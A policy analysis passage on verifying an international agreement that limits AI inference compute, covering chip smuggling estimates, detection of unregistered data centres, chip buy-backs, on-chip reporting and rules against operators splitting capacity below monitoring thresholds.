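Smuggling offers the best evidence of how many chips escape a government's controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Epoch AI's newer *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch's estimate differs from MIRI's range partly because the two use different units. Counted as chips, it is 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1.09 million, nearly all of which lies inside MIRI's range.

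The bottom of MIRI's range now looks too low. Epoch lists public allegations covering about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Prosecutors haven't proved most of these cases, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but many other cases have probably gone undetected. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, did arrive at a figure of around 100,000 H100s in an earlier study, by estimating the stock held in December 2024 by sellers behind 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and the estimate leaves out chips already sold.

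Epoch calculated its estimate in two ways. One starts with the alleged diversions, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers handling about 200 to 12,000 chips each. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods draw on press investigations, and some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence.

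The share of smuggling that is discovered is the biggest unknown. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents had reached China, a 10% rate would imply a total of 1.5 million, while an 80% rate would imply fewer than 190,000.

An inference agreement could not just add the estimated 660,000 to its unmonitored remainder, because many of the smuggled chips may be in data centres that would file declarations if China joined. Smuggling them broke American export rules, but selling them inside China is legal. Their owners might still hesitate to declare them for fear of exposing their suppliers, so it would help if the United States promised not to use declarations in export-control cases. The estimate does show how many chips a system that tracks sales can miss. If 3%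 of the invented fleet went missing in the same way, that would be 300,000 H100-equivalents.

### Finding hosts that should have registered

The published tools for finding chips that the balance shows are missing work at very different scales. In the table, the sizes for satellite images and electricity data come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and those for sales records and interviews come from ratings in the MIRI draft, which are the drafters' judgements.

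| Tool | Smallest cluster it finds reliably (H100-equivalents) | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | about 10,000 | nobody's |
| Electricity data | about 10,000, with other evidence | power companies |
| Sales records | about 1,000 | chip sellers and resellers |
| Interviews | about 100 | staff and contractors |
| Whistleblowers | no fixed size | an insider |
| Challenge inspections | any size, given an address | the host's government |

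#### Sales records

Records from chip makers, distributors and server builders would also let officials look for buyers that never registered. Officials might notice a company with no room to store or use most of the servers it bought. In an indictment, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of NVIDIA servers to such a company, a front that passed them on to China.

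Missing chips are harder to interpret when the company that imported them also runs a real business. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA's catalogue of the company's data centres showed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 could mean smuggling, and US officials are looking into the company's chief executive, but Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips were diverted.

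Small orders and second-hand sales are harder to trace. The MIRI drafters rate sales records as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 1,000 or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16.

#### Satellite images and electricity

Cooling equipment makes a data centre recognisable from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of around 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers is unusual.

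Cooling equipment stops being a useful clue as sites get smaller. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a host can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

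For an inference limit, this means satellites would probably miss most of the middle tier. On the Pareto distribution used for the coverage curve, only about 38 of the 400 mid-sized hosts would have more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites would be unlikely to reveal any of the other 360 that failed to register, and even the larger hosts could escape notice by spreading their chips over several sites.

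Satellite images are more useful for checking sites that inspectors already know about than for finding hidden ones. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compared images of two large data centres, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with company announcements and found inconsistencies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre survey combines images with building permits and company statements, documents that a host hiding from inspectors would avoid leaving.

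Electricity data have a similar limit. A power company can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but the user may not be a data centre. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that inspectors could check them all. At a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have similar loads.

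All these sizes assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. A state could put chips inside a real aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every smelter. They think buried power lines would show up during construction. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and that some naval reactors generate more, so a government could power a large site without using the grid. Baker and colleagues say inspectors should also look for hidden rooms in declared data centres, where heavy power use and cooling would not look suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

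#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews can reveal clusters that technical monitoring misses, because someone has to sell the hardware, install it and repair its cooling. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing hardware vendors, data-centre operators and heating and ventilation technicians, who move between sites and would notice one that isn't on the list. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments could have such programmes running within a year.

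The MIRI draft would void any confidentiality agreement that stops someone from reporting a violation, ban retaliation against whistleblowers and their relatives, and require the parties to offer them asylum. MIRI also considered paying informants, but worries that governments would see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

Few people know what a small host does, so a whistleblower is less likely to expose one. But Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers could still be effective against a large project split across many small clusters, because the project as a whole needs many people. Insiders are therefore more likely to expose an inference company running 100 secret sites than 100 unconnected hosts that each neglected to register.

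Inspectors could also pose as customers. Scher and colleagues propose sting operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips, and the same approach would work for inference. A host that sells to the public has to advertise, so an official could buy its service and check whether it appears on the register. This would cost very little, but it wouldn't find a company that runs models only for itself.

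#### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at another party's request. In the MIRI draft, a government presents its evidence to an Executive Council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. If it approves, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accused and the accusing country must approve the inspectors.

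A day's warning does less harm when inspectors are looking for an unregistered host than in a routine inspection. A registered host can hide a forbidden model by deleting it, but an unregistered host breaks the rules just by having the chips, and to hide them it would have to get the servers past the officials outside. Inspectors would recognise a data centre as soon as they entered.

The draft caps these inspections at 20 a year in any one country, though the council can change the number. Suppose 300,000 H100-equivalents are missing in one country. If they are in 30 sites of 10,000, then 20 visits based on accurate tips would uncover two-thirds of them. If they are in 600 sites of 500, the same 20 visits would uncover 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3%. For inference, where small sites are nearly as useful as large ones, the cap would need to be much higher, or domestic police would have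 to do most of the searching.

The need for consensus is a more serious weakness. The two founding members hold most of the world's AI chips, and each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both verify independently with their own intelligence services, but other countries would have to trust what those services chose to reveal.

### Moving small clusters into monitored buildings

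An agreement could require owners of small clusters to move them into monitored buildings, as the MIRI draft does for clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, instead of relying on inspectors to find them. The owners would still own the chips. A tiered agreement could apply this rule to exempt operators above, say, 50 H100-equivalents. In the invented fleet, that would cover the same 200,000 H100-equivalents as lowering the declaration threshold to 50, but inspectors would watch a few buildings instead of about 1,500 more hosts.

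Housing 200,000 H100s would take about 260 megawatts at Scher and Thiergart's figure. That is a lot of spare capacity to find at once, and Scher and colleagues concede that centralising chips may take longer than locating them because it may require building more space. Inspectors would also have to accompany the shipments to keep chips from disappearing on the way. Otherwise the method is ready to use, since companies already rent space in other people's data centres and run servers remotely.

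Scher and colleagues don't consider a remote access requirement onerous, but some owners have their own chips because they need them on site. A hospital may have bought servers so that patient records never leave the building, and a factory may need answers within milliseconds or during an internet failure. An agreement could exempt these uses, but each exemption would return some capacity to the unmonitored remainder.

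Small hosts would also bear the costs of transport, rent and downtime. One suggestion is that the US government could use its power to take private property for public use, which requires fair compensation. That would shift some of the cost to taxpayers and probably lead to more lawsuits.

The rule could leave large cloud companies with even more of the market. They own most of the suitable buildings and also compete with the small hosts that would move in. A landlord who sells inference could raise a tenant's rent or learn from its power use how busy it is. Independent operators or public agencies could run the buildings instead, though they would need time to acquire them. Governments might also object, because concentration makes chips easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. The drafters regard this as an advantage, but a small country may be reluctant to make its entire AI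 capacity an easy target.

### Buying chips back

A buy-back puts less pressure on small owners because they can refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright, or let owners keep them and offer benefits such as subsidised electricity for moving them to monitored buildings. Officials would also buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

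At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying the 200,000 H100-equivalents held by operators with 50 to 500 each would cost $6.2 billion, and buying the whole exempt tail would cost $15.5 billion. Chips lose value as newer ones arrive, so the price would probably be lower. Subsidising electricity would be far cheaper. An H100 and its supporting equipment use about 11,400 kilowatt-hours a year, so at 10 cents each, free power for 200,000 of them would cost roughly $230 million a year. Governments could start either programme quickly because they already have purchasing experience.

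Law-abiding owners would accept a buy-back and hand over capacity that posed little risk, while owners who planned to break the rules would keep their chips or sell them on the black market. In two smuggling cases that Epoch lists, the resale price was around $50,000 a chip, well above the normal price that a government would offer. Buy-backs would also use public money to remove many small hosts from the market, which would benefit the large providers that picked up their customers.

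New chips would soon replace the ones that governments bought. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in a year and small operators kept their 5% share, their capacity would rise from 500,000 to 1.25 million H100-equivalents. A buy-back therefore makes sense only after chip makers have begun tracking every new sale. It could then be a one-off expense, because the untracked stock can only shrink once every new chip is on record. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips would be necessary only when an agreement begins, for the same reason.

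### Building reports into the chips

Small clusters wouldn't have to move if their chips could report their own location and activity. A chip could show roughly where it is by exchanging messages with several servers at known places. Messages can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Another device would count the operations the chip performs, which is close to the measurement needed to enforce a limit on inference compute.

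*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build such a counter. The first scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which reduces an allowance as the chip works and requires a new licence when the allowance runs out. 10,000 circuits with fewer than 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100. The second puts a separate processor between the chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof case. This is easier to protect, but anyone who breaks the processor defeats the whole system, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip. The third, and cheapest, uses the performance counters that H100s already have. Engineers designed them for finding faults, and anyone with access to the chip's control software can reach them, so Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined cheat.

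None of this is ready for an international agreement. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips have the feature. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years after the development work, if someone was already tracking the chips. Less secure versions could be available within months through a software update, but owners could decline it. The drafters suggest bundling it with security patches, which would work best on owners who have no reason to avoid monitoring.

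Four years may be too pessimistic. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the change would provide 40% of the world's capacity after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But small operators are likely to buy old chips second-hand, so the exempt tail would change last. A successful limit on inference would also slow sales and keep old chips in service longer.

The main technical objection to on-chip reporting is security. MIRI warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the chip's location. A state could do this on a large scale, but a small hosting company probably couldn't. Since most exempt providers are small firms, on-chip reporting may work better on them than on the governments it was mainly meant to check.

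It would also burden those firms least, because they would only have to keep the feature switched on. Their privacy would depend on what the chip sends. Location and an operation count reveal nothing about a customer's questions, but a location record could help a government find a dissident group's servers. Inspectors would still need a register of buyers, because location alone wouldn't show that 50 clusters in different cities had the same owner.

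Many governments would object more strongly to remote shutdown, which the MIRI draft lists among the possible features. With it, the council could disable chips whose use it couldn't verify. A country outside the council would be buying hardware that Washington and Beijing could jointly turn off, so it might prefer to develop its own chips, which no one else could count.

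## Deterring operators from splitting below a threshold

Even if inspectors knew where every AI chip was, they would still have to work out which ones belonged together. In the invented fleet, hosts with fewer than 500 H100-equivalents file no reports, which gives larger operators a reason to look like several small ones. The exemption is fairly safe if the hosts below the line are unrelated hospitals, universities and local hosting firms, but much less safe if 50 of them work for the same client.

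### Three ways to split

Suppose someone with 20,000 H100-equivalents wants to leave the monitored tier. If the rule counts each company separately, the owner could set up 50 companies with 400 H100-equivalents each. If it counts each building separately, one company could spread the same chips over 50 sites. A developer that owns no chips could also rent small amounts from many independent hosts until it had 20,000 H100-equivalents. Each host would be truthful about its own size, and the hosts might not know about each other.

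Companies also split their capacity for ordinary reasons. They set up subsidiaries for tax or liability purposes, put inference sites near customers to reduce delays, and rent from several hosts to get a better price or keep running during an outage. An agreement therefore needs either a rule that adds up linked capacity whatever the reason for the links, or a way to prove the reason.

Writers on training limits call this practice "structuring", a banking term for breaking a large cash deposit into small ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what cloud companies can do for regulators, points out that one cloud company can easily see a customer's job spread over its own data centres, but that when the job is spread over several companies, none of them sees all of it. It adds, however, that to get under a training threshold a developer would need more than ten cloud companies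 with enough capacity, which would be hard to find without attracting attention.

Inference offers less reassurance because hosts of any size can do the work. In the invented fleet, about 1,500 hosts have between 50 and 500 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 200,000. A developer could reach 20,000 by renting all the capacity of 150 average hosts. That is a tenth of the band's capacity, so other customers would probably notice prices rising. A developer that wanted only 2,000 could rent from about 15 hosts with hardly anyone noticing.

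### How companies respond to a monitoring line

The Large Taxpayers Unit of Spain's tax authority checks companies with more than €6 million in reported revenue more thoroughly than others. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found an unusual number of firms just below that threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. An earlier version of the study, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, used the accounts of nearly every Spanish firm from 1999 to 2007.

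In another early draft, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated that a firm at the margin cut its reported revenue by up to 7.5% to stay below the unit's threshold. Firms also grew more slowly as they approached the threshold, and those below it appeared to misreport their labour and material costs too.

If hosts only cut their capacity by 7.5% to get below a threshold, an inference agreement could ignore it. With a threshold of 500 H100-equivalents, a cut of that size would work only for hosts of up to about 540. The hypothetical fleet has about 21 hosts between 500 and 540, which together hold 11,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the world total. Splitting is a larger problem because it could bring a host of any size below the threshold.

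The Spanish firms bunched more below the threshold in industries where transactions leave a longer paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that monitoring effort and traceable information reinforce each other, so firms had the most reason to avoid the monitoring unit where it could check their figures. AI chips are also easy to trace, so negotiators should expect hosts to react strongly to the threshold.

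Bunching below the threshold is at least visible. If chip makers' sales records showed many hosts with 450 to 499 H100-equivalents, inspectors would know which hosts to check. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would also let the head of the treaty's technical body immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered when waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Hosts would probably then bunch below the new threshold, so a one-off check of those near the old one might achieve more.

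### What network speed can reveal

The MIRI draft's limit of 25 gigabits per second between machines suits ordinary training, in which many copies of a model process different data and combine their weight updates after every step.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate the network traffic from training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Each training step produces about 1.3 terabytes of corrections to the weights. At one step every ten seconds, a machine would need a bandwidth of roughly 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) a second, more than 30 times the draft's limit.

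Copies of a finished model can answer customers without combining their results, so none of the customer traffic has to pass between sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip machine answering customers with the same model sends out at most about 1.4 megabytes (11 megabits) a second. At that rate, a fleet would need more than 2,000 such machines, with over 150,000 chips, for its customer traffic to reach 25 gigabits a second.

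Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between two linked machines with two NVIDIA A100 chips each. Training sent about a gigabyte a second, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second, 100,000 times less. They propose limiting traffic between machines in declared data centres to one megabyte a second, which is enough for inference and far too little for ordinary training. Even image generation stayed under this limit, peaking at around 700 kilobytes a second.

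The researchers then tried DiLoCo, in which each machine trains alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges corrections. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still showed up as bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. The test was very small, and it relied on monitoring software that a dishonest host could falsify. The researchers also say their detection method can't tell one model's inference from another's.

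A speed test can separate training from inference quite well, but it doesn't show whether two inference sites have the same operator. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because sites that exchange no data would pass at any limit.

The test is getting weaker for training too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a warning that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable" because developers can now spread large-scale training over connections a hundred times slower. It also reports a broader objection from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would take unrealistic control over all computing infrastructure. His objection is harder to answer for inference than for training. The best reply is probably that an agreement doesn't have to control all computers if its parties can track who owns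 the specialised chips.

### MIRI's limit on memory

MIRI amended its draft in April 2026, after a simulation suggested that a determined developer could train large models on many clusters of 16 chips or fewer. MIRI announced the change in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), and Rahman (2026) gave the details a month later in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

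Rahman imagined a well-funded developer that keeps every cluster within 16 H100-equivalents, connects the clusters by consumer internet at 100 megabits a second, and trains for up to two years. The simulator totals the computation the chips could do and subtracts the losses from training this way, based on published experiments. For example, when clusters rarely exchange updates, their copies of the model diverge, and combining their work becomes less efficient as the number of clusters grows. The table gives the cheapest arrangement the simulator found for each of several sizes of training run.

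| Training run (operations) | Clusters | Hardware cost | Memory per cluster | Computing left after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the MIRI draft's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1,280 GB | 80% |
| 10²⁵, the EU AI Act's threshold | 34 | $31 million | 2,304 GB | 37% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵, the estimate for GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 2,304 GB | 26% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 4,000 GB | 15% |
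| 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 1,280 GB | 39% |

The definition was amended because it counted only arithmetic speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, as the memory column shows. Fifty older A100s count as slightly less than 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, more than three times the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s. With more memory, each cluster can train a larger model, which reduces the losses. Under the new definition, a cluster also has to register if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory.

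Rahman calculates that this change cuts the largest model an unregistered cluster could train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many clusters to get a model of the same quality. Rahman estimates that the change raises the cost by roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ operations. This figure is better than the "nearly doubles" in MIRI's announcement because Rahman's paper is later and fuller.

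In the simulator's results, the amendment also has no effect on runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, the smallest and largest in the table. The cheapest arrangements for both already use clusters with exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so they would stay unregistered at the same cost. The new limit affects only the runs in between.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Rahman estimated the main losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The largest published run of this kind trained a model with about 73 billion weights and used fewer than 5 × 10²³ operations. Rahman is confident that such training could cross the legal thresholds but is not confident about the exact costs above 10²⁶ operations.

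#### What carries over to inference

The cost penalty for splitting up training doesn't apply to inference. Rahman estimates that training on scattered clusters costs about three times as much as training in one place, and at GPT-4's scale it wastes almost three-quarters of the computing. Scattering inference sites wastes almost no computing, so an operator with five times as many sites would mainly pay more for rent and staff.

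The memory limit would still be useful. Suppose a copy of a model needs 640 gigabytes, the memory of eight H100s. Under the old definition, a site could have 50 A100s and hold six copies, though each would run more slowly than on H100s. Under the new one, it could have only 16 A100s and hold two copies, the same number as a site with 16 H100s under either definition. For inference, the amendment removes the advantage of old chips that have more memory relative to their computing power, which is worth doing because small operators tend to buy second-hand. At a line of 500 H100-equivalents, the matching limit would be 40,000 gigabytes. Without it, an exempt host could own almost 1,600 A100s with about 127,000 gigabytes.

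Rahman thinks the amendment is valuable mainly because it forces an evader to run more clusters, and more sites mean more people who might report them. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a chip register with location checks as highly effective against private evaders, but less effective against states. In its announcement, MIRI refers to tens of thousands of sites. The higher threshold in a tiered inference agreement removes much of this protection. Hiding 20,000 H100-equivalents takes 1,250 sites under a 16-chip threshold but only 41 under a 500-chip threshold.

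### Counting linked hosts as one

Under an aggregation rule, linked hosts count as one host toward the threshold. Inspectors can apply the rule without proving bad intent, but they have to be able to detect the link.

#### By owner

The simplest rule adds up the chips of every company with the same ultimate owner. Inspectors would need to identify that owner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chip sellers could do this, using methods chosen for US export controls that could work within about a year. For buyers that look risky, the seller would record parent companies, subsidiaries, shareholdings, directors and beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company. The seller can then search commercial databases for hidden connections, but will miss any that the data doesn't cover.

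Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective. The checks happen only once, before the sale, so an agreement would also have to make owners report later changes.

Chips reach small buyers through a few large distributors and many resellers. An owner who bought from ten resellers would look like ten small customers, and only the chip maker or distributor could see the total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest closer checks on any customer that buys more than a set number of chips in 12 months. They worry that sellers might not report such customers, so they propose that officials compare the reports with shipping records.

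Public ownership registers would help deter splitting, but governments can withdraw them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) described a US rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require companies to disclose who owns or controls them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the rule.

The ownership rule also has to specify how to count partly owned hosts. Suppose an investor owns 40% of each of three hosts, and each host has 400 H100-equivalents. If the rule counts only the investor's share, the total is 480 and the group stays exempt. If it counts each host in full, the total is 1,200 and the group is no longer exempt. Counting in full is safer, but it also brings in some investors who have no say in what the hosts do.

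The United States briefly had a rule of this kind for chips. The AI diffusion rule, an export regulation issued in January 2025, set quotas for buyers in much of the world and applied them by corporate parent, so a company couldn't get a second quota by opening a subsidiary. The government rescinded the rule that May, before most of its requirements applied, so there is no record of how well officials could have enforced it.

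#### By who controls the jobs

An operator can run a site without owning it, for instance through a long lease or a front company. A rule based on control would count sites together if the same people could start, stop or redirect the work on them. The MIRI draft's definition leans toward this approach, because it covers chips "networked to perform workloads together" at any speed. In its April announcement, MIRI admitted that banning such networks doesn't make the ban enforceable.

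The evidence would come from the software that manages the sites. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training models over the internet on computers that anyone can volunteer. One central service decides which machines may join and stores every contributor's account and machines, along with each machine's role and recent activity. An inference fleet would need similar records, because whoever sends requests to the sites has to know which ones are running and which models they have loaded.

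Inspectors would learn more from that database than from watching the network, because *Agora*'s machines contact the central service only to join, to check whether it has admitted them, and to renew their credentials. The database may be hard to obtain if it is in another country, but inspectors should be able to tell from a single site's settings which service the site reports to.

Using the same software doesn't prove common control. Thousands of unrelated hosts run the same free inference programs, and some marketplaces pass each request to whichever independent host is cheapest. A workable test would be whether the central service can override the machines' owner. Under that test, the hosts in a marketplace would count as separate operators, but a front company that runs whatever it receives would count as part of the fleet.

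#### By customer

Neither rule catches a developer that rents from many independent hosts. Catching one requires adding up what each customer uses across all the hosts. The *Know-Your-Customer* paper notes that cloud companies probably already look within their own services for a single customer posing as several, to stop people from getting round their terms of service. Adding up usage across companies would take a channel for sharing information, which the paper also proposes.

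*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could look at how much data a customer's machines exchange and with which addresses, but expects this to be difficult unless the companies share what they see. The method is even weaker for inference, because the rented machines don't need to contact each other. The paper also warns that work on customer checks is advancing too slowly.

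Comparing bills across hosts would be more direct. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of how much computing capacity each cloud company has supplied to each customer, which they call new but moderately effective. Small hosts file nothing in a tiered agreement, so they would need at least one duty, perhaps to report the identity and chip-hours of any customer that rents more than 50 H100-equivalents. Hosts would be unwilling to show rivals their customer lists, so the reports should go to the inspectorate, which could add them up in private.

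The developer should also have to declare its total, since only it already knows the figure. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to state that they do no research on other companies' chips, and lying about this would be much riskier if dozens of hosts were reporting the same customer. Someone who rented through 50 shell companies would still get past the customer rule, and inspectors would again have to find out who owned them.

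Compute use is harder to total for customers who pay by the token. A host knows how many tokens it sold, but the chip-hours needed to produce them depend on the model, the chip and how well the host batches requests. For large customers, a separate token threshold for each common model might be enough.

### Making the split itself an offence

Aggregation rules put linked hosts back into the monitored tier, but they don't punish anyone for having left it. US banking law punishes a similar kind of evasion. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a page by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates, and some customers responded by making several smaller deposits. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to divide up transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report, even if the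 money was obtained legally. The offence covers deposits at one bank or several, and it also applies to anyone who attempts the split or helps with it.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to ten years, and the fine doubles, if the person breaks another US law at the same time or if the split is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Until September 1994, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had acted wilfully, which the Supreme Court had read to mean knowing that the splitting was itself illegal. Congress then changed the law, and the Justice Department tells prosecutors that they need to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report.

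An inference agreement could require its members to ban dividing companies, sites or rentals to avoid a declaration, much as banking law bans splitting cash deposits to avoid a report. A ban on knowingly helping would be especially useful because it would reach resellers, landlords and hosts. Resellers and landlords are the people most likely to notice that an operator is splitting its chips, just as a bank clerk can notice a customer who brings in $9,000 three days in a row.

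Proving that a host split up to avoid monitoring would be harder than proving that a bank customer split deposits to avoid reporting. There is seldom a good reason to make a string of deposits just under the limit, but a company can nearly always give a business reason for a subsidiary. In some cases, the timing of the split would help show its purpose. If a host with 20,000 H100-equivalents became 50 companies in the month after governments announced the threshold, a court could reasonably ask for an explanation. An agreement could go further and count any group that divided after a certain date as one host unless it justified the change.

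The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would bar governments from breaking up or reassigning chips so that a covered cluster no longer met the definition, and would bar anyone from rotating small stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Governments would also have to avoid keeping chips in so many places that monitoring them all became infeasible, and to consolidate them if the technical body asked. For inference, this requirement may be more practical than the prohibitions, since inspectors would have to show only that there were too many sites to monitor, whatever the purpose of spreading out the chips.

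### Inspecting in proportion to capacity

Aggregation and prosecution both depend on finding the links between the split operators. Inspectors can also reduce the reward for splitting by changing how they choose which operators to visit.

If 60 visits a year are assigned at random among the 400 mid-sized hosts, each host has a 15% chance of a visit, whether it has 600 H100-equivalents or 20,000. A host with 20,000 could reduce its chance to zero by splitting into pieces below 500, which are exempt. An alternative is to select hosts in proportion to their capacity and include the small ones. The mid-sized hosts hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so 60 visits a year is one per 25,000 H100-equivalents. Extending that rate to the 500,000 held by exempt hosts would take another 20 visits a year.

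The average number of visits stays the same however a host divides its chips. At one visit a year per 25,000 H100-equivalents, a host with 20,000 can expect 0.8 visits a year. If it splits into 50 pieces of 400, each piece can expect 0.016 visits, which still adds up to 0.8.

Splitting lowers the chance of receiving at least one visit from 80% for the undivided host to about 55% for 50 pieces with independent draws (1 − (1 − 0.016)⁵⁰). The chance falls because some visits that would have reached different owners now reach two pieces of the same one. Most of the drop comes from the first split, since the chance is already down to 64% with two pieces of 10,000 each. Thousands of tiny pieces would still have about a 55% chance between them.

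| Pieces | Expected visits a year | Chance of at least one visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 58% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 55% |

The deterrence inequality for mid-sized hosts requires a fine of more than a quarter of the gain from cheating when the chance of detection is 80%. When the chance is 55%, the fine must exceed about 0.8 times the gain, an amount most hosts could still pay.

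This assumes that exposing one piece exposes all 50. If inspectors can't connect the pieces, each is a separate small offender with a 1.6% risk, and the fine would have to be more than 61 times that piece's gain to deter it. Drawing by capacity therefore works much better alongside aggregation rules. Inspectors visiting one site should check its management software, lease and chip invoices, which might lead them to the other 49.

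Changing how chips are drawn can also restore the 80% chance for known groups. Suppose inspectors list all the world's chips by owner, pick a random starting point, and choose every 25,000th chip. Any 20,000 consecutive chips on the list would have an 80% chance of including a chosen one, whether they were in one building or 50. Inspectors could list hosts together if they merely suspected a link, for example because the hosts share a director or a reseller. A wrong guess would not change an innocent host's chance of a visit.

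These measures all need a register that includes the chips of hosts below the threshold. Without one, an owner who splits into unregistered pieces would still face zero risk. Small hosts might not have to file anything, because chip makers and resellers could register the chips when they sell them, but the register would also have to cover second-hand sales.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a register of chip serial numbers and owners for export controls, with a cheap way to test it. Officials would pick serial numbers at random, ask the holders to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office within a day or two, and return the chips after checking them. Each chip is equally likely to be selected, so dividing chips among companies or sites doesn't change the expected number of requests. They rate the method highly effective but expect it to be costly to administer, and would begin in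 a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

For an inference agreement, the same method would reach small hosts that are too expensive to visit regularly. A chip's arrival on time shows that its registered holder still has access to it, but not what it was running or for whom, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites.

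## How much unmonitored capacity an agreement can tolerate

Registers, aggregation rules and capacity-weighted inspections would reduce unmonitored capacity but never eliminate it. How much of it an agreement can tolerate depends on what the agreement limits. If it caps AI research at 2 million H100-equivalents, 100,000 unmonitored ones would add only 5%. But those 100,000 could, in under three hours, finish a training run that the MIRI draft bans.

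### Adding up the remainder

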